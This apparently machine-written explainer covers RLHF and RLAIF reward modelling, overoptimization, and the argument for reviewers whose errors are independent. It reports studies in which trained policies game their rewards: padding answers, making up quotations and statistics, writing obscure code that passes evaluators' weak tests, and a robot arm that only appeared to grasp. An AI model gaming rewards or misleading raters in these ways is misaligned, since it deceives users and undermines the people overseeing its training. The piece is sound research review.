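# Human and AI feedback as training rewards: reward hacking and the case for varied reviewers

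## How reviewers' judgments become a reward, and how the reward is gamed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for a good summary or a helpful answer, so RLHF bases the reward on the choices of people who compare responses and pick the better one. A later variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), uses another language model to make the comparisons.

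A reviewer here is any human rater or AI judge whose judgment contributes to the reward. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

A policy earns reward by satisfying its reviewers, usually by doing the task better but sometimes by other means, such as padding an answer because reviewers mistake length for thoroughness. The harm depends on which mistakes the reviewers make. With several reviewers, it also depends on whether they all make the same mistakes, which matters more than the number of reviewers.

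Google DeepMind (2017) described a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from around 900 pieces of human feedback. A neural network called the "reward predictor" learned from that feedback and supplied the robot's reward. Developers now train language models in much the same way.

### From a comparison to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the sequence that most later work follows. It starts with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating answers written by people. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a reviewer marks which one is better, a choice recorded as a preference label. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise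 comparisons.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example of a preference label. Someone asked several models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more courteous. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice.

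The next step turns a pile of such labels into a reward model, which is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the reviewers' choices. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged.

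The reward model can then score responses that no reviewer has read, and this is what makes the method affordable. In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E denotes the average over prompts and responses. The policy is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the probability that the policy gives a response divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. The number τ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. If the policy is ten times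 as likely as the starting model to give a response, the penalty for that response is about 2.3τ.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into a single style of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores can be trusted only for such responses.

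### When the reviewer is a model

In RLAIF, an AI model labels the responses instead of people, and the later training steps can stay the same. In the version that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) calls canonical, the AI judge receives instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and must continue with "1" or "2". The researchers use the probability of each continuation as the label, so it can be 60/40 rather than a plain choice like a person's. Because the order of the candidates can sway the judge, they run every comparison in both orders and average the results. They then train a reward model on these labels as they would on human ones.

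A reward model trained on human or AI labels becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". It learns from responses that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's new responses resemble those less and less as it changes. Their alternative, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model and has the judge rate each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Because the judge has to run on every response, Lee and colleagues chose a smaller one for these runs to save computing.

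Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, gives the judge written principles to apply. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless model without human labels for harm. In the first phase, a model answers prompts that people designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises its own answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training examples. The second phase is RLAIF. A judge reads a conversation, two responses and a principle, such as one that opens "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and picks a response. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They fitted one reward model to the resulting 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness, together with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

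People still judged helpfulness directly, and they governed harmlessness through a page or so of principles. Bai and colleagues also reported that drawing from 16 principles gave a notably more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout, although this was an impression from reading outputs and they gave no figure. This is an early hint that variety in the judging helps. However, 16 principles are not equivalent to 16 reviewers, because one model applies them all and may well overlook the same harm under different wordings.

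### Two ways for the reward to be wrong

Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of when it can happen. The definition compares a true reward with a proxy, the stand-in that training actually uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the true reward and the proxy rank in opposite orders.

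In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, hacking is impossible, because a higher proxy score never goes with a lower true one. If the proxy counts only the attic, hacking becomes possible. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Few people would have guessed that the proxy could safely ignore one room but not two.

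Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every possible policy is available, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it ranks all policies equally. In every other case, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will make such a change, but it does rule out a useful reward that is safe under any amount of optimisation.

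*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes two ways the proxy can go wrong in RLHF. The reviewer may be mistaken about what is good, or the reward model may wrongly predict the reviewer's judgment.

The standard example of a mistaken reviewer comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people watching approved, so their labels were wrong, and a reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would have been wrong too. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who built them, 16 of them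 newly documented, and concludes that such behaviour is commonplace.

In their work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether new readers and the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edits made a summary shorter, readers preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model 62.6% of the time. The reward model had learned a stronger bias toward length than that of the people whose judgments it was trained to predict. A policy can therefore gain reward by adding padding that reviewers would not have rewarded.

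The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More labels from the same reviewers help a reward model predict their judgments more accurately, including the mistaken ones. Direct RLAIF removes the reward model and its errors, but the policy then trains directly against the judge, whose own errors remain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI judge's blind spots and linguistic biases pass into the reward, where a policy can learn to exploit them.

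It can be hard to tell whether the judge or the reward model is at fault. When Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional models too long, the models began to attach boilerplate to most replies to hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The judge may have favoured such phrases, or the reward model may have generalised too far from a few kind answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, which suggests that the judging was at least partly at fault.

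### Reward rises while quality falls

Reward hacking often follows a recognisable pattern. Early in training, the reward and the quality of the responses rise together. Later, the reward keeps rising while quality levels off and then drops. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Stiennon and colleagues observed reward hacking with human labelers. They trained policies against one reward model, using drift penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with references written by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

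Mapping the whole curve this way would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human reviewers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a small model and used the gold model to check how quality had actually changed. They optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

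Both produced the rise and fall, and simple formulas fitted the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strong the later decline is. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined less as optimisation went on. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then found that it still held with n up to 60,000.

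Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Random noise in the reward can make gains look larger than they are without making quality fall. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed and vary equally. Choosing the response with the highest reward then selects partly for lucky noise, but half of every apparent gain is real, so quality still rises with the reward.

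Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that an overoptimized policy does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts. The problem is that the reward no longer tracks the goal.

The drift penalty is the obvious defence, and Lambert calls it the main one used in practice. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, it only stopped the policy at an earlier point on the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have, and did not improve quality at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on training settings.

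The amount of optimization that is safe depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The measured peaks closely fitted the square root of log M, though for the smallest reward model log M itself fitted almost as well. Either way, the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. Increasing their number five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

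All these experiments measured quality by the judgment of a reviewer, either a human or a gold model, so they could detect only failures in which the reward model disagreed with the reviewer. If a policy had learned to fool the reviewers themselves, as the robot arm did, the reward model's scores and the reviewers' scores would both have kept rising. Detecting that kind of failure requires ground truth, meaning an independent check such as an answer key.

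### Why a second reviewer might help, and when it would not

The people who judged the robot arm watched it through a camera that the hand was blocking. Someone watching from the side would probably have seen the gap between the hand and the object. Similarly, a response that fools one reviewer may not fool another if their mistakes differ, which is the simplest argument for reviewer diversity.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends mostly on whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that each reviewer accepts 30% of wrong answers, and that an answer earns reward only if both accept it. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the first reviewer accepts 300. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the second accepts 30% of those 300, so 90 wrong answers earn reward, or 9% of the total. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 300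 earn reward, and the second reviewer adds expense without lowering the 30% rate.

Real pairs mostly fall somewhere between. If the second reviewer accepts 60% of the answers that fooled the first, 180 get through. In every one of these cases each reviewer's own false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is the same 30%. Testing reviewers one at a time therefore cannot reveal how well they will work together. Numbers do not settle it either, since a third independent reviewer would cut the rate to 2.7% and a third identical one would leave it at 30%. (A formula for correlated reviewers turns the degree of overlap into an effective number of independent ones.)

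Agreement between reviewers is not much of a guide to whether their judgments are right. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which OpenAI's researchers considered high for so complex a task. But two people who both overrate long answers will often agree and both be wrong, and collecting more labels does not remove an error they share. Disagreement may be just noise, which is an easier problem because random errors tend to cancel as labels accumulate. Aouad and colleagues added enough randomness to their labels to reverse a third of them, and the peak gain still grew with the number of comparisons in roughly the predicted way.

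The same reasoning applies to reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed scoring responses with several reward models, so that a flaw in one need not determine the reward. This can help when the models make different errors in predicting reviewers' judgments, but it won't correct errors they all learned from the same mistaken labels.

Requiring both reviewers to accept an answer can also increase the share of correct answers rejected, especially when the reviewers' errors are independent. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct answers, the pair rejects 19%, whereas two reviewers with identical errors would reject only 10%.

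The 9% figure describes wrong answers before any training. Training makes whatever earns reward more frequent, including the kinds of wrong answer among the 90. With a second reviewer that makes different mistakes, fewer kinds of wrong answer earn reward, but how long this protection lasts depends on how easily the policy can learn to produce the ones that still do.

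## Google's comparison of human and AI labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether AI labels train models as well as human labels do, by training the same small model once on each kind of label. If AI labels trained worse models, few developers would use them, and the particular mistakes of AI judges would hardly matter. Bai and colleagues had used AI labels for harmlessness a year earlier, but they didn't compare them with human labels for the same task. The PaLM 2 models in the Google experiment are now several generations old, but the experiment remains the standard reference. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still cites it as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue.

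The team chose three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The human labels came from public datasets in which people had chosen between two responses, with about 92,000 pairs for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs. The researchers fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small against each. The baseline was the small model before this training. Human evaluators ranked the models' responses in about 2,000 sets, with three evaluators for each set.

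For summaries, evaluators preferred the AI-labelled (RLAIF) policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled (RLHF) policy to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between the two policies was not statistically significant in either task. When evaluators compared the two directly, they chose the AI-labelled policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. For harmlessness, evaluators rated each reply on its own because many pairs were equally safe. They rated 64% of the baseline's replies harmless, 76% of the human-labelled policy's and 88% of the AI-labelled policy's. The AI-labelled policy's lead was statistically significant.

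Some of the gain over the baseline came from writing longer summaries. Both trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters on average, against 132 for the baseline. A statistical correction for length lowered the win rates for summaries from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, so the two kinds of label still performed about equally well.

The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the trained policy beat the baseline on summaries 68% of the time. With direct RLAIF, in which the same small judge scores responses during training, the policy won 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. In the dialogue run, the judge and the untrained policy were the same model, so the model improved by learning from its own scores.

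### What a tie between finished models leaves open

Each policy in the comparison was a snapshot from a longer training run. The researchers took four snapshots with high rewards, asked a language model how often each beat the baseline, read about a dozen responses themselves, and kept the best. That is a sensible way to get a good model, but it leaves out any later stage at which reward rises and quality falls. Suppose one policy starts to decline after 2,000 steps and the other after 8,000. Stopping each at its best point could produce a tie, even though one reward was much easier to game. A fair test of resistance would measure quality throughout both runs, well past their peaks. (Google DeepMind's later debate experiment did train a policy long enough for it to game an AI judge.)

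Even the chosen snapshots showed a small sign of gaming. Summaries from both policies often ended in stray full stops or spaces, which Lee and colleagues thought might be reward hacking. They removed these with a program before evaluators saw the summaries, which helped evaluators concentrate on the content but also hid a flaw that both policies may have been exploiting.

The evaluators were people, so they probably shared some mistakes with the people who labelled the training data. If both groups overrated confident answers, for example, the evaluators would have given the policy trained on human labels undue credit for them. This makes the tie somewhat stronger evidence in favour of the AI labels.

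### Whether the gain came from feedback or from a stronger model

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned how much AI feedback itself improves models. Many open models of the time were first trained to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on judgments from the stronger GPT-4. The second step therefore introduced a better teacher model as well as a new training method.

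The researchers separated the two by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the source of the answers. For models first trained to imitate GPT-3.5, feedback from a GPT-4 or Claude judge raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points in most cases. But models trained only to imitate the judge's own answers did as well or better, and adding the judge's feedback to that training brought little or no further gain. The test should have favoured AI feedback, because the model that supplied the labels also scored the results.

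A simulation in the same paper suggests a reason. It has 100 possible answers, and the teacher typically gives answers around the 80th percentile, while the student gives answers around the 40th. Feedback can only reinforce answers that the student produces, and few of those are excellent. Copying the teacher gives a better result, even though the teacher isn't perfect.

Google's main finding holds despite this criticism. The policies trained on human and AI labels started from the same baseline, so weak starting data could inflate both gains but would not explain why they were about equal. The dialogue run in which the model judged itself is also hard to explain this way, since there was no stronger model to imitate and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. Copying PaLM 2 Large's summaries might still have worked as well as training on its labels. Sharma and colleagues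 warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would bother to write. Their study also used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model.

### Winning more comparisons while satisfying fewer requests

A second challenge concerns the win rate itself. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Tencent on labels from GPT-3.5. Human evaluators then read responses to 240 prompts and judged which of two responses was better, and whether each response, taken alone, was honest, harmless and helpful enough to satisfy the request.

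The trained model won 58.13% of comparisons with its earlier version, but the share of satisfactory responses fell from 62.92% to 58.33%, or from 151 prompts to 140. Late in training, the share fell to 54.58% while the reward kept rising.

| Stage of training on basic AI labels | Win rate against the starting model | Satisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 62.92% |
| Early | 51.45% | 62.50% |
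| Middle | 58.13% | 58.33% |
| Late | 54.37% | 54.58% |

Both changes can happen at once because a comparison doesn't record whether either answer was good enough. If training makes 30 satisfactory answers more detailed and introduces errors into 11 others, the model can win more comparisons than it loses and still satisfy 11 fewer requests. Li and colleagues read the responses and found roughly this pattern. Most wins came from better style in answers that were already satisfactory, and the added detail brought more false statements and faulty reasoning.

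The researchers traced the problem to the labels. When people checked samples, they found that the AI judge had picked the right response 78% of the time for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple choice, which is no better than chance. The judge tended to reward detail and style even where it should have judged correctness. To fix this, the researchers compared each response with a standard answer before asking the judge about the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. A model trained with these labels, and with some extra training on harmful prompts, satisfied 65% of requests and won 56.87% of comparisons.

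A drop of 11 prompts could partly be chance, but the average score on four standard benchmarks, which do not depend on anyone's preferences, also fell, from 47.26 to 39.42 after 360 steps. With the remedy, the score was 47.31 at that point, although longer training eventually lowered it too.

The study did not train a policy on human labels, so it cannot show that people would have been better reviewers. The human evaluators gave more wins to the model that satisfied fewer requests, and human preference labels might have rewarded the same polish. The result is therefore at least as much a reason to distrust win rates, including Google's, as to distrust AI judges.

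In Google's harmlessness test, each reply was rated on its own, and the AI-labelled policy did best. In a small check of 70 summaries, evaluators found no significant difference between the AI-labelled and human-labelled policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Google's AI labels were for summaries and conversation, where they may be more reliable than in mathematics.

### How often people and models agree

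Lee and colleagues also measured how often their AI judge chose the same response as the human labeller. With the best prompts, it did so 78% of the time for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Stiennon and colleagues had found 73–77% agreement between people on the summary data, so the judge seemed to agree with a person about as often as another person would. The 78% may overstate the judge's agreement with people, since it covers only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident.

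*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to label pairs from the same summary dataset and from the helpful-dialogue data. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's choices with those of three students on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. It allowed ties, so random choices would agree 33% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a simpler question, whether a response broke a stated rule, and found much higher agreement.

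| What the reviewers judged | Person with person | AI judge with person |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Bansal and colleagues | 69% | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue, Bansal and colleagues | 70.1% | 72% |
| Chatbot answers, Cui and colleagues | 54.7–58.1% | 59.7% |
| Rule violations, *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 86.7% |

Some studies compare the AI judge with a majority vote rather than with individuals, which makes it look better. In Cui and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with individuals 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed with one another about which argument was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while the AI judge agreed with their majority 72% of the time.

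Part of such a gap can come from the vote. Suppose every reviewer, human or AI, independently picks the better response 75% of the time. Any two of them will agree 62.5% of the time. A majority of three people is right about 84% of the time, so the AI judge will agree with that majority about 67% of the time. This is higher than the 62.5% agreement between two people, even though the AI judge is only as accurate as each person.

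In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) correct for this by comparing each person's ratings with the pooled ratings of the others. They studied ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 fell short of people on every overall comparison and did not consistently improve on the older judges from the original studies. Choosing items because raters disagree about them makes those raters look unreliable, so almost any outsider looks good beside them. On the code summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo, an older judge, seemed to beat people, but a person put in the judge's place showed a lead of similar size.

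### Which disagreements a policy can exploit

Even a fair agreement rate is a poor measure of how easily a policy can game the judge. Two judges could each disagree with people on 300 of 1,000 pairs, the first at random and the second only by picking the longer response where people chose the shorter one. Both would agree with people 70% of the time, but only training with the second would teach a policy to pad its answers.

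The mathematics of random errors explains the difference. If a judge reverses each label with probability ε, whatever the responses contain, then a response that should win with probability p will win with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε at 0.3, an 80% chance of winning falls to 62%, while a 50% chance stays at 50%. The better response still wins more often as long as ε is below one half. Random errors weaken the signal, but they don't systematically reward worse responses. With few labels, a reward model can still learn a chance pattern as if it were a real preference, and a policy could exploit that error until more labels corrected it.

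People's errors can be systematic too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn errors that push labels in one direction, and that raters who work under the same conditions may share them. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites concerns that more than 25% of the labels in the dialogue data Google used are noise, so the AI judge may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with people.

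A policy can exploit a systematic error in the labels only if it can trigger that error. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the summary in the same position both times in 18% of cases, and in 94% of those it picked the first position. A policy cannot exploit this position bias because it does not control where its response appears, but it does control the length and style of its answers.

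Google also found a case where the reward model that agreed more often with humans produced a worse policy. The team trained two reward models on AI labels from different prompts. One matched held-out human choices 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, but evaluators preferred the policy trained with the second 59% of the time. The kind of errors the reward models made probably mattered as well as how many they made, though one pair of policies is weak evidence.

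Researchers have to look at the direction of disagreements to tell whether they are systematic. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human majority differed seven times about whether an answer was complete, and the model was stricter every time. If the direction were random, all seven would go the same way about once in 64 trials.

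*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with recent models. Users submitted their own data, compared two AI-written analyses, and voted for one. On a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each agreed with the users 66–67% of the time. The disagreements were systematic. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the AI judges. The judges chose the analysis with more tool calls (steps such as running code or inspecting data) 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users.

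In 37 of the pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, and the judges chose it 67.6% to 78.4% of the time. The judges decided which report was more correct, so the comparison partly measures their consistency and needs an independent check. Still, users and judges seem to have different weaknesses. A policy trained on the users' votes might learn to add charts, and one trained on the judges' votes might learn to make a show of checking its work.

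Such differences are a reason to use both kinds of reviewer. Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries by training one reward model on the human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone. Pooling labels is a weak use of variety because a policy can still earn partial reward for a trick that fools only one group. Requiring both groups to approve would block that trick. The test also compared only finished policies again, so it could not show whether the mixed reward would have taken longer to game.

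## Two experiments in which rater approval reinforced unwanted behaviour

Google's evaluators had no answer key, so nobody could tell from their votes how often a policy had won by fooling them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by training models on tasks with known answers and asking people to check the results. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, later described a different problem, in which raters judge quality correctly but still reinforce a bias they do not favour. More varied raters might help with the problem of raters being fooled, but would do little about this second one.

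### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues' reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the policy chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The programming task came from the APPS benchmark. The policy wrote a Python program to solve each algorithm problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

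Automated rewards replaced human raters during training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Human verdicts on programs were too scarce to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

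After training, people judged outputs from the starting models and the trained policies without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators from the freelance marketplace Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct reading verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and between $1 and $9 for a programming verdict, depending on whether it was correct and how confident they were.

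Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely moved.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

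The last column gives the false-positive rate on questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong, so harder questions do not explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they did not become lazier. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading setups and for 90% in programming, which is too many for a few gullible people to account for the result.

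Such a general weakness would make adding more raters less useful. Even if three evaluators with independent errors all had to approve an answer, the share of wrong answers they approved would rise from about 7% to about 28% if each evaluator's false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

### How the policies won people over

The starting model already invented evidence for its wrong answers, but evaluators often found the evidence irrelevant. Some of its arguments also switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the model argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. In an answer about the costs of open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

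In programming, the trained policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the starting model's error. The reward had trained the policy to pass the kind of simple tests that the evaluators wrote. An evaluator who tried large numbers or unusual inputs might have caught more errors.

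As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main experiment, so reinforcement learning alone was not enough to produce the effect. The policy trained on the reading task gave generally unconvincing explanations, since only its answers earned reward, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure.

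The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on these policies, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that both models in the reading task lacked essential information. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward only what sounded right. The policy received fewer than 500 tokens from the start of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these openings did not contain enough information to answer the question. The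 policy could therefore seldom work out the answer, and the obvious way to get reward was to guess and argue confidently for the guess.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task. With the original code, the reward rose while correctness slipped, much as in the 2024 paper, and the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, correctness rose from 36% to 70% over the run, along with the reward.

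In a further test, they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. The policy learned little, but correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy improved little at the task, but it cannot be the only reason correctness fell in the original setup. The older model or the original prompts probably contributed.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two setups. In the programming setup, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

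A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They write that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. A table of training data in the 2024 paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but the paper describes the whole procedure as standard RLHF. One commenter observed that later papers had cited the result as a natural example of misleading behaviour.

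The human measurements still hold for these policies, because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. It is unclear how often ordinary training would produce such policies. The safest reading is that when the source of the reward cannot check an answer, a policy can learn to argue well for a wrong one. Human raters are in a similar position when they are rushed or lack the documents or expertise to check.

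*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general concern. In its experiment, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On questions about products, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Training on users' own ratings was partly responsible for the flattery in a 2025 ChatGPT update. Chandna and colleagues accept that such training has made deployed models misleading, but they doubt that the 2024 experiment is strong evidence about training on paid raters' judgments.

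### How well recent models persuade

Wen and colleagues trained policies with only 7 billion parameters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Models and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions by text chat. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them.

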